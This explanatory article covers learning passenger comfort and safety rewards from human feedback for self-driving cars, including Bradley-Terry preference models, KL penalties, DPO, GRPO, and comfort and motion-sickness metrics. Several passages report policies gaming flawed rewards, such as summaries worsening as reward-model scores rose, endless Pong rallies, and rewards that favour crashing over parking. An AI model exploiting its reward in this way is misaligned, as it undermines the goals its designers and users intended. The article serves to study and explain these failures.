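# Learning rider comfort and safety from human feedback in self-driving cars

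## What is a reward model, and what would it do in a self-driving car?

A self-driving car uses data from its cameras and other sensors to plan a path. In many recent systems, a single neural network, called a *policy*, takes in images, the car's speed and a navigation instruction, and outputs the planned path. Most policies first learn by copying recorded human drivers, and developers then refine them using another signal of good driving. A *reward model* can provide this signal. It is a second neural network, trained on human judgements, that takes in a piece of driving and outputs a number predicting how well people would rate it. Researchers developed the method for simulated robots, video games and language models. It is appealing for cars because passengers care about many things that a count of crashes leaves out.

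A car trained only to avoid collisions might come up behind a slow van and swerve into a tight gap in the next lane. The manoeuvre would get a perfect training score because the car hit nothing, even though the swerve made the passenger grab the door handle.

A few terms make the failure precise. The car's *trajectory* is its planned or driven path over a few seconds, stored as positions at fixed times. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, for instance, describe each point by two coordinates and a heading. One time step is a *frame*. A *reward* is a number attached to what the car did, and *reinforcement learning* (RL) adjusts a policy by trial and error so that the rewards it collects go up. In the standard formulation, which Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, set out, the policy picks an action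 at each step, a reward $r_t$ comes back, and training pushes up the expected value of the *return*:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the reward is −1 in a frame with a collision and 0 in every other frame, the swerve has a return of 0, and so does a gentle lane change made after waiting two seconds for a bigger gap. More training will not teach the car to prefer the gentle lane change, because training increases the return, which is the same for both.

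### Copying human drivers

Human drivers mostly don't swerve like that, so an obvious remedy is to copy them, which is called *imitation learning*. The policy plans a trajectory for each of many thousands of recorded scenes, and training reduces the average distance between its trajectories and the ones the human drivers took. This gives the policy basic competence, and most driving systems still start this way.

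However, distance from the human path is a poor measure of comfort. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of how developers refine driving policies after the copying stage, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that two trajectories can be about equally far from the expert's while only one involves needless hard braking and acceleration. Suppose a human drives at a steady 10 metres per second, and the log records her position every half-second. One planned path stays 25 centimetres ahead of hers at the same steady speed. Another alternates between 25 centimetres ahead and 25 centimetres behind at each time step. Both are off by 25 centimetres at every recorded point, so a loss based on distance gives them the same penalty. But the second car covers 4.5 metres in one half-second and 5.5 in the next, so its speed alternates between 9 and 11 metres per second. This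 takes repeated braking and accelerating at around 4 metres per second squared, which riders would find very uncomfortable.

Distance from the human's path can also be a poor measure of safety, and Shang and colleagues give two examples. In an emergency stop, a plan that runs a few metres ahead of the human's path may hit the car in front, while one that lags a few metres behind is usually safe, but the common squared-error loss penalises both equally. In overtaking, a deviation that adds little to the loss can take the car out of its lane and into a collision.

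Small mistakes can also compound. Yang and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly off the lane centre and, because its actions determine what its cameras show next, drifts further until it leaves the road. Good drivers seldom get into such positions, so the logs contain few examples of how to recover.

Even a policy that copied its drivers perfectly would drive the way people drive, which may differ from the way they want to be driven. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the standard limits of learning from demonstrations, since people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early paper on language models, suggests in passing that imitating human drivers may be substantially less safe than driving to satisfy human preferences,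 but it includes no driving experiment.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

Many engineers write a reward for smoothness by hand, but fixed rules tend to miss details such as whether the car yielded at the right moment. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) gets the reward from people's judgements. Earlier researchers had trained simple systems on human preferences, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. Its policies played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. While a policy practised, the software cut out pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and a person marked the better clip in each pair, taking three to five seconds on average. A reward model learned to predict those choices, and the policy trained on the model's reward estimates. These steps ran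 at the same time, so new comparisons kept arriving as the policy changed.

The purpose of a reward model is to save human effort. RL needs a reward for every step of practice, which may last thousands of hours, and people can't supply that many. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions, and the reward model scored all of them.

One of the demonstrations used the racing game Enduro, where the researchers wanted a car that stayed level with the traffic instead of passing it. They made roughly 1,300 comparisons themselves. After 4 million frames of play, the car kept almost exactly even with other moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, although changes in the background disrupted this. Staying level with traffic is very different from keeping a passenger comfortable, but it is still a preference about how a car drives, and Christiano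 and colleagues trained the car to follow it without writing down a formula.

For a real car the procedure would have three steps.

1. **Collect preference pairs.** The policy proposes two trajectories for the same scene, and a person marks one as better. Asking for a comparison is easier than asking for a score out of ten, since people's absolute scores wander.
2. **Fit a reward model.** The network adjusts its numbers until the trajectories that people preferred tend to come out higher.
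3. **Train the policy.** RL changes the policy so that its trajectories earn more from the reward model.

The link between the choices in step 1 and the numbers in step 2 is usually the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into ratings. Chess ratings work on a similar principle. In the version that Christiano and colleagues used, the reward model gives every frame a reward $\hat r$, and the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B depends on the two sums:

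$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(A_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(A_t)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(B_t)\right)}$$

Suppose each clip has ten frames. In clip A the car changes lanes smoothly and every frame gets 0.2, for a total of 2. In clip B the car swerves for two frames, which get −0.3 each, and the other eight get 0.2, for a total of 1. The formula gives $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A 73% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, so it is about 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. If the person picked B, training pushes the two totals towards each other, and enough such answers reverse their order.

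Two consequences of the formula matter for cars. First, only the difference between the totals counts. Totals of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a reward of 2 does not mean "comfortable", or anything else, without another trajectory to compare it with. Second, the person judged whole clips and did not score individual frames. Ten frames at 0.1 each would also add up to 1, and would explain this choice just as well as two bad frames would. Working out which moments caused a judgement about the whole clip is called *credit assignment*. People can't simply label the frames instead, because a single frame shows so little of what a rider feels.

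Human choices are also noisy. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, which would lower the 73% in the example to about 71%. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured agreement in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on InstructGPT, the OpenAI language model that made RLHF widely known. They hired about 40 contractors to rank the model's answers, and two contractors agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. Reward models fitted to some contractors' choices predicted the choices of others with 69.6% accuracy. The contractors were trained and could reread the text, whereas a passenger experiences a lane change only once, so there is no strong reason to expect better agreement about driving.

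### Training the policy without breaking the reward model

Step 3 can go wrong because the reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, and RL searches for whatever behavior raises the model's score. If nobody compared normal driving with creeping along at walking pace, the model's score for creeping is a guess, and if that guess happens to be high, the policy will learn to creep.

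Developers therefore usually add a penalty for straying from the starting policy. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give as standard, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

For a car, $x$ is the scene, $y$ is the trajectory and $\hat r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the whole trajectory. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ comes from imitation learning. The second term is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trajectories that the new policy produces, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. $\beta$ sets how heavily the new policy is penalized for moving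 away from the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, a trajectory that the new policy makes eight times as likely as the old one did loses $0.1 \times \log 8$, or about 0.21, from its reward, so a dubious trajectory has to score high enough to make up for that loss.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable, and it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single output. To test what happens as the penalty weakens, the researchers trained a range of policies against one reward model, some lightly and some hard, and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, the reward model kept predicting improvement while people rated the summaries worse, and eventually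 its scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. Christiano and colleagues had earlier seen a version of this in the game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

It is less clear how much protection the penalty itself gives. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a separate "gold" reward model stood in for true human opinion. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same whatever the size of the penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Staying close to familiar behaviour also doesn't help if the reward itself is wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a coding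 bug that reversed the sign of the reward while training still pulled the model towards natural language. The model wrote coherent text that was as bad as possible by the standard people had set. A car with the same fault might drive plausibly, but in the ways its passengers most dislike.

### DPO and GRPO

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from the penalised objective above, whose best policy has a known formula: the reference policy's probability for each output, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn the formula around and the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the scene. That term would be very expensive to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same scene, so it cancels. What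 remains is a loss that applies to the policy directly:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred trajectory, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the function that earlier turned a difference of 1 into 73%. Training raises the probability of the preferred trajectory relative to the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. This method doesn't need a reinforcement-learning loop, but it also doesn't produce a separate reward model that could score trajectories nobody has compared.

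*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) keeps the reward but changes how the policy learns from it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method used by Ouyang and colleagues, trains an additional network to estimate the expected reward, then compares each output's result with that estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, introduced GRPO to remove the need for that network. The policy produces a group of outputs for the same problem, and a reward model scores each one. An output's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four trajectories for one junction with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the first trajectory more likely and reduces the probability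 of the last. A KL penalty still applies, as a separate term in the loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, because GRPO relies on comparisons within the group, developers often use far more samples per prompt than they would with PPO; *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

Group comparison provides nothing to learn from when all the trajectories in a group get the same reward. The car whose reward depends only on collisions would have this problem on an ordinary road, where dozens of sampled lane changes would involve no crashes and get identical scores. Yang and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem in current systems. After imitation learning, policies stay close to the demonstrations, so their samples are similar, and nearly all of them score well in routine scenes.

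### What driving developers do now

According to Yang and colleagues, most of the RL methods that developers now apply to driving policies after imitation use some form of GRPO. Reward models fitted to human judgements are one option among several in driving. Often the reward comes instead from rules that a simulator can check, such as whether the car hit something or left the road. The survey also covers methods that copy a stronger "teacher" system and DPO-style methods that learn from preference pairs.

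Preference pairs need not come from people. Shang and colleagues build theirs automatically from a set of trajectories proposed by their policy. The winner is the trajectory with the best combination of a rule-based score and closeness to the human driver's path. In one of their two methods, the loser is the trajectory closest to the human's path among those that score badly on the rules. The policy thus learns from examples that look human but are unsafe, a sensible way to address the weakness of imitation described earlier. It reached 90.0 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a few seconds of planned driving while the other road users follow their recorded paths. That was 1.9 points above the best imitation-based method in the comparison. Yang and colleagues list its success rate as 30.62% on Bench2Drive, a simulator where other traffic reacts to the car. No passenger compared trajectories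 at any stage, so neither figure measures whether people would enjoy the ride.

A reward model that did reflect passengers' judgements would usually be used only in training, where it scores trajectories while the policy learns. The car would then drive with the finished policy alone. The reward model could also be used on the road. The policy would propose several trajectories for the scene ahead, the reward model would score them, and the car would follow the one with the highest score. Yang and colleagues note that this second use is limited because a moving car has very little time for extra computation, and because choosing among candidates cannot produce a trajectory that the policy never proposed. For example, if every candidate brakes too hard, the reward model can only select the least unpleasant one.

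## What makes a ride feel uncomfortable or unsafe?

Hard braking or a swerve throws passengers about within a second, while motion sickness builds over many minutes of braking and cornering, even if no single manoeuvre is unpleasant. Passengers also watch the road, and a closing gap can frighten them even when the car is moving smoothly. Any of these may be why someone marks one drive as better than another, but the reward model receives only their choice, without the reason for it.

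### Acceleration, jerk and direction

Passengers feel acceleration as a push from the seat or a pull against the belt, whether the car is speeding up, braking or turning. *Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed (m/s³). If a car's braking builds up steadily to 3 m/s² over 1 second, the jerk is 3 m/s³. If it builds up over 0.2 seconds, the jerk is 15 m/s³, although the peak deceleration is the same. The slower build-up increases the stopping distance. From 15 m/s (54 km/h), the car needs about 45 metres to stop with the 1-second build-up and about 39 metres with the 0.2-second one.

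*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) measured how people react to different levels of acceleration and jerk. The 23 participants sat with their eyes closed in the front half of a Toyota Yaris, mounted on a moving platform. The platform delivered 136 short pulses in random order, forwards, backwards and to either side, each speeding up in one direction and then slowing to a stop. Peak accelerations ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s², and jerks reached up to 15 m/s³. Participants rated the discomfort of each pulse relative to an average pulse that counted as 100. Afterwards they wrote down which numbers they would call "excellent", "so-so", "terrible" and so on, which let the researchers put everyone's ratings on one scale.

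Peak acceleration was the best predictor of discomfort. The table gives the highest peak acceleration, in m/s², that still received each rating. The values apply to smooth, wave-shaped pulses with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³. The last two columns use the researchers' estimated fixed offsets for those directions.

| Rating | Forward | Backward | Sideways |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
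| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

Anything stronger was "terrible". The researchers suggest the upper end of "so-so" as the acceptable limit. Sideways motion was the worst, as they had expected, because a seat supports the body less from the side than from behind.

The result for jerk is harder to interpret because, for a given peak acceleration, a pulse with higher jerk was also shorter. Twelve of the 23 participants found pulses with higher jerk less uncomfortable, six found them more uncomfortable, and five showed no clear effect. A smooth pulse that peaked at 1.1 m/s² lasted about 0.86 seconds at a jerk of 8 m/s³ and about 0.46 seconds at 15. Some participants said afterwards that the shortest pulses were over too quickly to bother them, while others disliked the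 stronger kick. In the braking example, both cars hold 3 m/s² until they have almost stopped, so the passenger in the high-jerk car feels the stronger kick but the braking isn't much shorter. De Winkel and colleagues did not test braking of that kind, and they accept that high jerk may well make it more uncomfortable. *Research on the Comfort of Vehicle Passengers* found that both acceleration and jerk were correlated with passengers' comfort when the vehicle was speeding up, but the two tend to rise together on the road, so the correlation doesn't show how much jerk adds to discomfort.

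Jerk is also hard to measure. It is calculated from differences between successive accelerations, which magnify noise, so researchers smooth the signal first. The jerk limits they report depend on how they smooth it. De Winkel and colleagues cite a Swedish rail study in which the sideways jerk limit was 0.42 m/s³ with one filter and 1.18 m/s³ with another. Storing a trajectory as one position every half-second also loses information about jerk. Braking that builds up over 0.2 seconds has twice the jerk of braking that starts 0.1 seconds earlier and builds up over 0.4 seconds, but the stored positions differ by less than 2 centimetres.

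Published limits for acceleration differ widely. ISO 22179, an international standard for adaptive cruise control, allows braking at 3.5 to 5 m/s² depending on speed, but de Winkel and colleagues note that it gives no empirical basis for these limits. *Impact analysis of cooperative perception on the performance of automated driving* repeats a common rule of thumb that a ride is comfortable if acceleration stays below 2 m/s² and jerk below 1 m/s³, though the simulator participants would have called a forward push of 2 m/s² "very bad".

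Passengers in a real car seem more tolerant. In *Balancing comfort and efficiency* (Carlowitz, Madigan and colleagues, 2026), 41 people rode around a test track in an automated car that braked for crosswalks and blind intersections at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². They generally preferred the two gentler rates, even though 2.5 m/s² is well into the simulator's "terrible" range. Part of the difference may be that they chose among three ways of braking, while people in the simulator rated a push on a scale from excellent to terrible. Being able to see the road probably also helped, because passengers who can see a crosswalk expect the car to slow down. The people in the simulator had their eyes closed, and they told the researchers that not knowing what was coming was uncomfortable in itself.

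Comfort also depends on how deceleration changes during braking. In *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (2024), another test-track study, passengers compared steady braking with two stepped patterns taken from a trained chauffeur's driving. They favoured the smoother stepped patterns overall but preferred steady braking at stop signs, a difference that a single limit on deceleration would not capture.

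### Motion sickness

Motion sickness comes from the whole journey. The international standard ISO 2631-1 estimates it with a *motion sickness dose value* (MSDV), which adds up acceleration over a trip of length $T$:

$$\text{MSDV} = \left(\int_0^T a_w(t)^2\,dt\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $a_w$ is the *frequency-weighted* acceleration, filtered to keep the slow oscillations that make people ill and suppress the rest. The filter is most sensitive at 0.17 hertz (Hz), or about one cycle every six seconds. In a mixed group of men and women, the predicted percentage who will vomit is one-third of the dose.

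Suppose a car in traffic speeds up and slows down in a five-second cycle, with a peak acceleration of 0.5 m/s² and a peak jerk of about 0.6 m/s³. Its speed varies by only 0.4 m/s either way. Acceleration this weak would rate about "good" on the simulator scale, and it easily satisfies the rule of thumb. However, the cycle is close to the frequency that causes the most sickness, so the filter leaves the acceleration nearly unchanged. The average of the squared acceleration is 0.125, which adds up to 450 over an hour. The dose is the square root of that total, 21.2, and the formula predicts that about 7% of passengers will vomit.

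At ten frames a second, that hour has 36,000 frames. Each contributes on average 1/36,000 of the total, so removing any one hardly changes the prediction. A two-second brake at 3 m/s², which every passenger would notice, would add at most 18 to the 450 and raise the prediction from 7.1% to 7.2%. A single frame also can't show the motion's frequency, because one cycle takes 50 frames. Recording when the passenger complains doesn't help either, because she may first feel ill while the car waits at a red light, and penalizing that frame would teach the car not to wait at red lights.

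The motion sickness formula in ISO 2631-1 is a poor fit for cars. *Beyond Seasickness* (Bos, Diels and Souman, 2022) traces it to research on seasickness that began when troops fell ill on ships in the Second World War. The formula accounts only for vertical motion and predicts only vomiting. A car's vertical motion is mostly too fast to cause sickness, while its braking, accelerating and cornering fall more within the range that does. Car passengers tend to feel drowsy, sweaty or dizzy long before they vomit, if they ever do. The formula also leaves out vision, although reading or looking at a screen makes carsickness more likely.

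Automation may make carsickness more common because it turns drivers into passengers, who are more prone to it. *Beyond Seasickness* estimates that 60–70% of passengers get carsick at some point. Only about 30% of people in cars today are passengers, so this amounts to roughly 20% of all occupants, but in a fully automated car everyone is a passenger. Surveys that ask about a shorter period get lower figures. In one cited by *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios*, 46% of 4,479 people in five countries had experienced motion sickness in the previous five years.

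*Advancing ISO 2631-1 by considering pre-emesis symptoms in carsickness* (Bos, Souman and colleagues, 2024) later tested the standard against milder symptoms. The researchers moved 96 people back and forth, side to side or up and down for up to 20 minutes at a time. The peak acceleration was always 2 m/s², while the frequency ranged from 0.06 to 3.2 Hz. Participants rated their symptoms on an 11-point scale every two minutes, and the researchers stopped a trial when someone reached 7. Sickness peaked at 0.23 Hz, about one cycle every four seconds, and higher-frequency motions caused more sickness than the standard assumes. The pattern was similar in all three directions. The researchers selected people with some history of motion sickness, so the experiment is better evidence about which motions are worst than about how many passengers would get sick.

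Bos and colleagues therefore propose a dose that combines all three directions:

$$\text{MSDV}_{3D} = \left(c_x\,\text{MSDV}_x^2 + c_y\,\text{MSDV}_y^2 + \text{MSDV}_z^2\right)^{1/2}$$

The coefficients $c_x$ and $c_y$ weight forward and sideways motion against vertical motion. The paper leaves their values to later publications, along with recovery and habituation. In the ISO formula the dose can only grow, so an hour of stop-and-go traffic followed by a quiet motorway gives the same dose as the reverse, although a passenger who had the quiet motorway last would probably get out feeling better. In the experiment, everyone's symptoms had largely faded within half an hour of the motion stopping.

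### Perceived risk

*Perceived risk* is how dangerous a situation feels to the person in the car. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) distinguishes it from actual risk, which people can overestimate or underestimate. A person supervising an automated car may intervene when nothing is wrong, or fail to recognise a danger that calls for intervention.

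Much of the evidence comes from motorway driving. In an experiment by He, Stapel and colleagues (2022), *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, 25 people sat in a simulator and supervised a car that steered and kept its distance automatically. Other vehicles merged in front of it and braked, and after each event the participants rated the risk. A formula fitted to their ratings predicts a score from 0 to 10:

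$$R = 9.384 - 2.473\ln(g) - 0.201\,b - 0.038\,y + 0.470\,s$$

Here $g$ is the smallest gap to the vehicle in front, in metres, and $b$ is the other vehicle's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes, so harder braking raises the score. The last two terms describe the participant: $y$ is the number of years with a driving licence, and $s$ is 1 for women and 0 for men. For a man with ten years' experience, if the merging vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the score is 3.9 when the gap shrinks to 15 metres and 6.6 when it shrinks to 5 metres. With a 5-metre gap but braking at only 2 m/s², the score is 5.4. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the gap, losing ten metres raises the score more at close range. Going from 15 metres to 5 adds 2.7 points, while going from 30 to 20 adds 1.0.

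*Time to collision* accounts for how fast a gap is closing, which the gap alone doesn't. It is the gap divided by the closing speed, so 20 metres closing at 5 m/s gives 4 seconds. People can see something similar, because an obstacle appears to grow faster as the time to collision shrinks. But if a car follows 10 metres behind a lorry and both travel at 25 m/s, the gap isn't closing and there is no predicted collision, even though few passengers would feel at ease. *Time headway*, the gap divided by the car's own speed, captures this case because it is only 0.4 seconds.

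He, Happee and Wang tried to cover such cases with one model. It calculates how much the car would have to change its speed and direction to avoid a possible collision, and weights the result more heavily at higher speeds. It also allows for the chance that a neighbouring vehicle brakes suddenly, or that the automated car controls its own motion imprecisely. These allowances roughly represent a passenger's uncertainty about what the cars will do next. The model generally did better than three alternatives on two sets of human ratings.

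A much larger study suggests that a single score misses much of what passengers feel. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 2,164 people videos of 105 scripted motorway events, cut into short clips, and asked them to rate the most dangerous moment of each clip. From these ratings, the researchers estimated how perceived risk rose and fell within each clip. In one clip of close following, it stayed at 5.4 throughout. In another, the vehicle ahead braked, and perceived risk rose to 5.1 and fell again. The two peaks are almost the same, but perceived risk in the second clip averaged only 2.8.

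The researchers estimated the curves by assuming that risk rises and falls in a particular shape, which they took from continuous ratings in a simulator, and by tying the timing to the scripted manoeuvres. When they tested the method on nine simulator events with continuous ratings, the estimates were off by about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale. All nine events involved a vehicle merging and braking, so the method has less support for other situations. The viewers also watched videos and felt no motion.

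The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the curves from the vehicles' movements. While risk was rising, the network relied more on signs of conflict, such as closing speed and how hard the car would have to brake. At medium risk, these signs accounted for 58% of the weight when risk was rising and about 43% when it was steady. While risk was falling, spacing and speed mattered more. People may weigh these factors differently from the network, but if they weigh them the same way, a 10-metre gap would frighten a passenger more when it is shrinking than when it is growing.

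Gap and speed leave out much of the scene around the car. In an account of its work on ride quality, the robotaxi company Motional gives the example of a passenger who complains that the car was going too fast at 35 miles per hour. The company says 35 feels much faster where the road narrows between parked cars. Its engineers had been collecting comments from test rides but had difficulty identifying the sequence of events that led to an uncomfortable moment. Motional says trained staff logged such moments on a tablet during the ride and that it also used biometric measurements, but it does not publish results for either.

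### A swerve, a hard brake and a failure to yield

A car that changes lanes by moving 3.5 metres sideways in one smooth motion over a time $T$ reaches a peak sideways acceleration of $2\pi \times 3.5 / T^2$. Halving the time makes the acceleration four times as large and the jerk eight times as large. A six-second lane change has a peak acceleration of 0.61 m/s² and a jerk of about 0.6 m/s³, while a three-second one reaches 2.4 m/s² and about 5 m/s³. This moves the lane change from "good" to "terrible" in the sideways column of the table. Applying the table to a lane change is an extrapolation, since the platform could move only about half a metre from its centre. One swerve hardly contributes to motion sickness, but an hour of weaving through traffic would.

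How dangerous the swerve feels depends on what the passenger can see. The worst moment for her may well be just before the car pulls out, as she watches the slow van ahead get closer. The greater danger may be a fast car coming up behind in the next lane, but she won't feel any risk from it unless she looks round. The formula based on gap and braking also misses that car, because it counts only vehicles directly in front.

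Passengers' reaction to a hard brake depends heavily on the reason for it. In the test-track experiment, Carlowitz and colleagues varied how early a pedestrian at the crosswalk came into view. Passengers were more willing to accept braking at 3.5 m/s² when the pedestrian appeared unexpectedly. At the blind intersection, however, the presence of an approaching vehicle affected comfort less than the rate of braking did. A visible reason can therefore make hard braking more acceptable, but not reliably. A reward model trained only on the car's trajectory could not learn even the clearer effect, that of the pedestrian, because the braking is identical with and without the pedestrian.

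A failure to yield may not show up in the car's motion. If the car crosses a junction at a steady 8 m/s and forces a cyclist to stop, its acceleration and jerk are zero and it adds nothing to the motion sickness dose. Late yielding is only slightly easier to detect. Suppose two cars approach a pedestrian on a crosswalk at 10 m/s. One starts to brake 30 metres away and needs about 1.7 m/s² to stop in time. The other starts 15 metres away and needs 3.3 m/s². The second car's passenger dislikes the harder braking, but the fright starts earlier, while the car travels from 30 to 15 metres away at constant speed and the passenger doesn't know whether it will stop. For that second and a half, the second car's motion is smoother than the first's.

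## Why not write the comfort rules by hand?

A computer can work out the acceleration, jerk and following distance of any trajectory, so a developer can write the reward as a formula without asking passengers anything. The usual formula has one term for each aim and adds them up at every time step:

$$r_t = w_p\,(\text{progress}) - w_c\,(\text{collision}) - w_j\,(\text{jerk}) - w_l\,(\text{distance from lane centre})$$

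The weights $w$ set how much of one quantity offsets another. If each metre of progress adds 1 to the score and each unit of jerk subtracts 0.5, two extra units of jerk offset one extra metre.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, examined the formulas that researchers use to train driving policies. Thirteen papers added the terms together, and nine set weights by hand. Nine papers left out comfort. Of the others, six penalised strong acceleration or braking, three penalised jerk, and four penalised sharp steering or counter-steering. Two specifically penalised hard braking, which the reviewers warn may conflict with safety, since a car sometimes has to brake hard. The most complete definition of comfort they found also covers right of way, but no paper implemented all of it.

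Developers have no suitable comfort standard to follow. According to the review, the prevailing industry standard covers vibration of the passenger's spine and depends on age, height and length of exposure. It is of little use for a robotaxi, whose passengers change often.

### How a comfort term can go wrong

The way a formula combines quantities matters as well as which ones it includes. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) has a typical comfort term. At each time step, it divides the acceleration, steering rate and jerk by their maximum values and averages the three results to get the penalty. The maximum acceleration is 8 m/s², and the maximum jerk is that figure divided by the length of a time step.

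Suppose a car stops from 15 m/s on a straight road, with time steps of 0.1 seconds, and the term uses the absolute value of each quantity. Braking gently at 1.5 m/s² takes 100 steps, each with an acceleration ratio of 1.5/8, for a total of 18.75. Braking hard at 5 m/s² takes 30 steps at 5/8, which also totals 18.75, because acceleration added up over time equals the speed lost, and that is 15 m/s in both stops. Jerk adds 0.375 for the gentle stop and 1.25 for the hard one. After dividing by three, the penalties are 6.4 and 6.7.

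The penalty for the hard stop is therefore only 5% larger than for the gentle one. The hard stop also gets the car to the same spot 3.5 seconds sooner, because the car can keep its speed for longer before braking. If the developer added a penalty of 0.01 per time step to discourage dawdling, the hard stop would get the higher return. Squaring the acceleration would fix this example by making the hard stop's penalty on that term 3.3 times as large as the gentle stop's, but the developer would have to spot the problem first.

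### What crash rate would a reward accept?

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight checks for mistakes in reward formulas and applied them to 19 papers on driving. In 13 of the papers, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as staying in the middle of the lane, passing other vehicles or not changing lanes. Adding such hints, called *reward shaping*, can speed up learning, but the hints are sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. In one racing game, the policy stuck to the middle of the track even where another line would have been faster, because doing so increased its reward.

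Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward formulas. All eight had written a weighted sum, watched the policy drive, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. These rewards therefore also depended on human judgement, but only that of a few researchers watching their own simulators. Weights chosen this way may suit only the learning algorithm and scenes the researchers were testing.

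Another check compares a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would choose the parked car, but of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could test this way, seven gave the crash a higher return. Most of these functions add points for speed or distance at every step, and the crash penalty is too small to cancel the points the car has already accumulated.

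The other two rewards put the parked car ahead of the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before parking became the better option. One of the two was a reward that Isele and colleagues had used in 2018 to train a simulated car to cross junctions. The car gets −0.01 for every 0.2-second time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed a crossing of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, and a limit of 20 seconds per attempt. The returns are then:

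- **Successful crossing:** 20 steps at −0.01, plus 1, which makes 0.8.
- **Crash halfway:** 10 steps at −0.01, minus 10, which makes −10.1.
- **Staying put:** 100 steps at −0.01, which makes −1.

Let $p$ be the probability of a successful crossing at which driving and staying put have the same expected return:

$$0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p) = -1$$

This gives $p = 9.1/10.9$, or about 0.835, roughly five successful crossings for every crash. Five full crossings and half of another cover about 110 metres. Under this reward, a car that crashed every 120 metres would score higher than one that didn't move.

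The second reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive, was the strictest of the nine, with a break-even point of about one kilometre per crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that a policy at this break-even point would crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

Fixing this takes an enormous crash penalty. Suppose the junction reward should favour driving only if the car covers at least 100,000 kilometres per crash. That is 5 million crossings, each worth 1.8 more than staying put, so the penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 9 million. Researchers avoid such penalties because a policy that still crashes often may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. Imitation learning now usually provides that starting policy.

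These formulas also set a fixed rate for trading comfort against other goals. Another of the rewards, from a 2019 paper by Min and colleagues on motorway driving, adds 0.5 for each overtake and subtracts 0.25 for each lane change and 10 for a collision. An overtake that needs one lane change therefore adds a net 0.25, so forty of them offset a collision, and the reward encourages a policy to weave through traffic.

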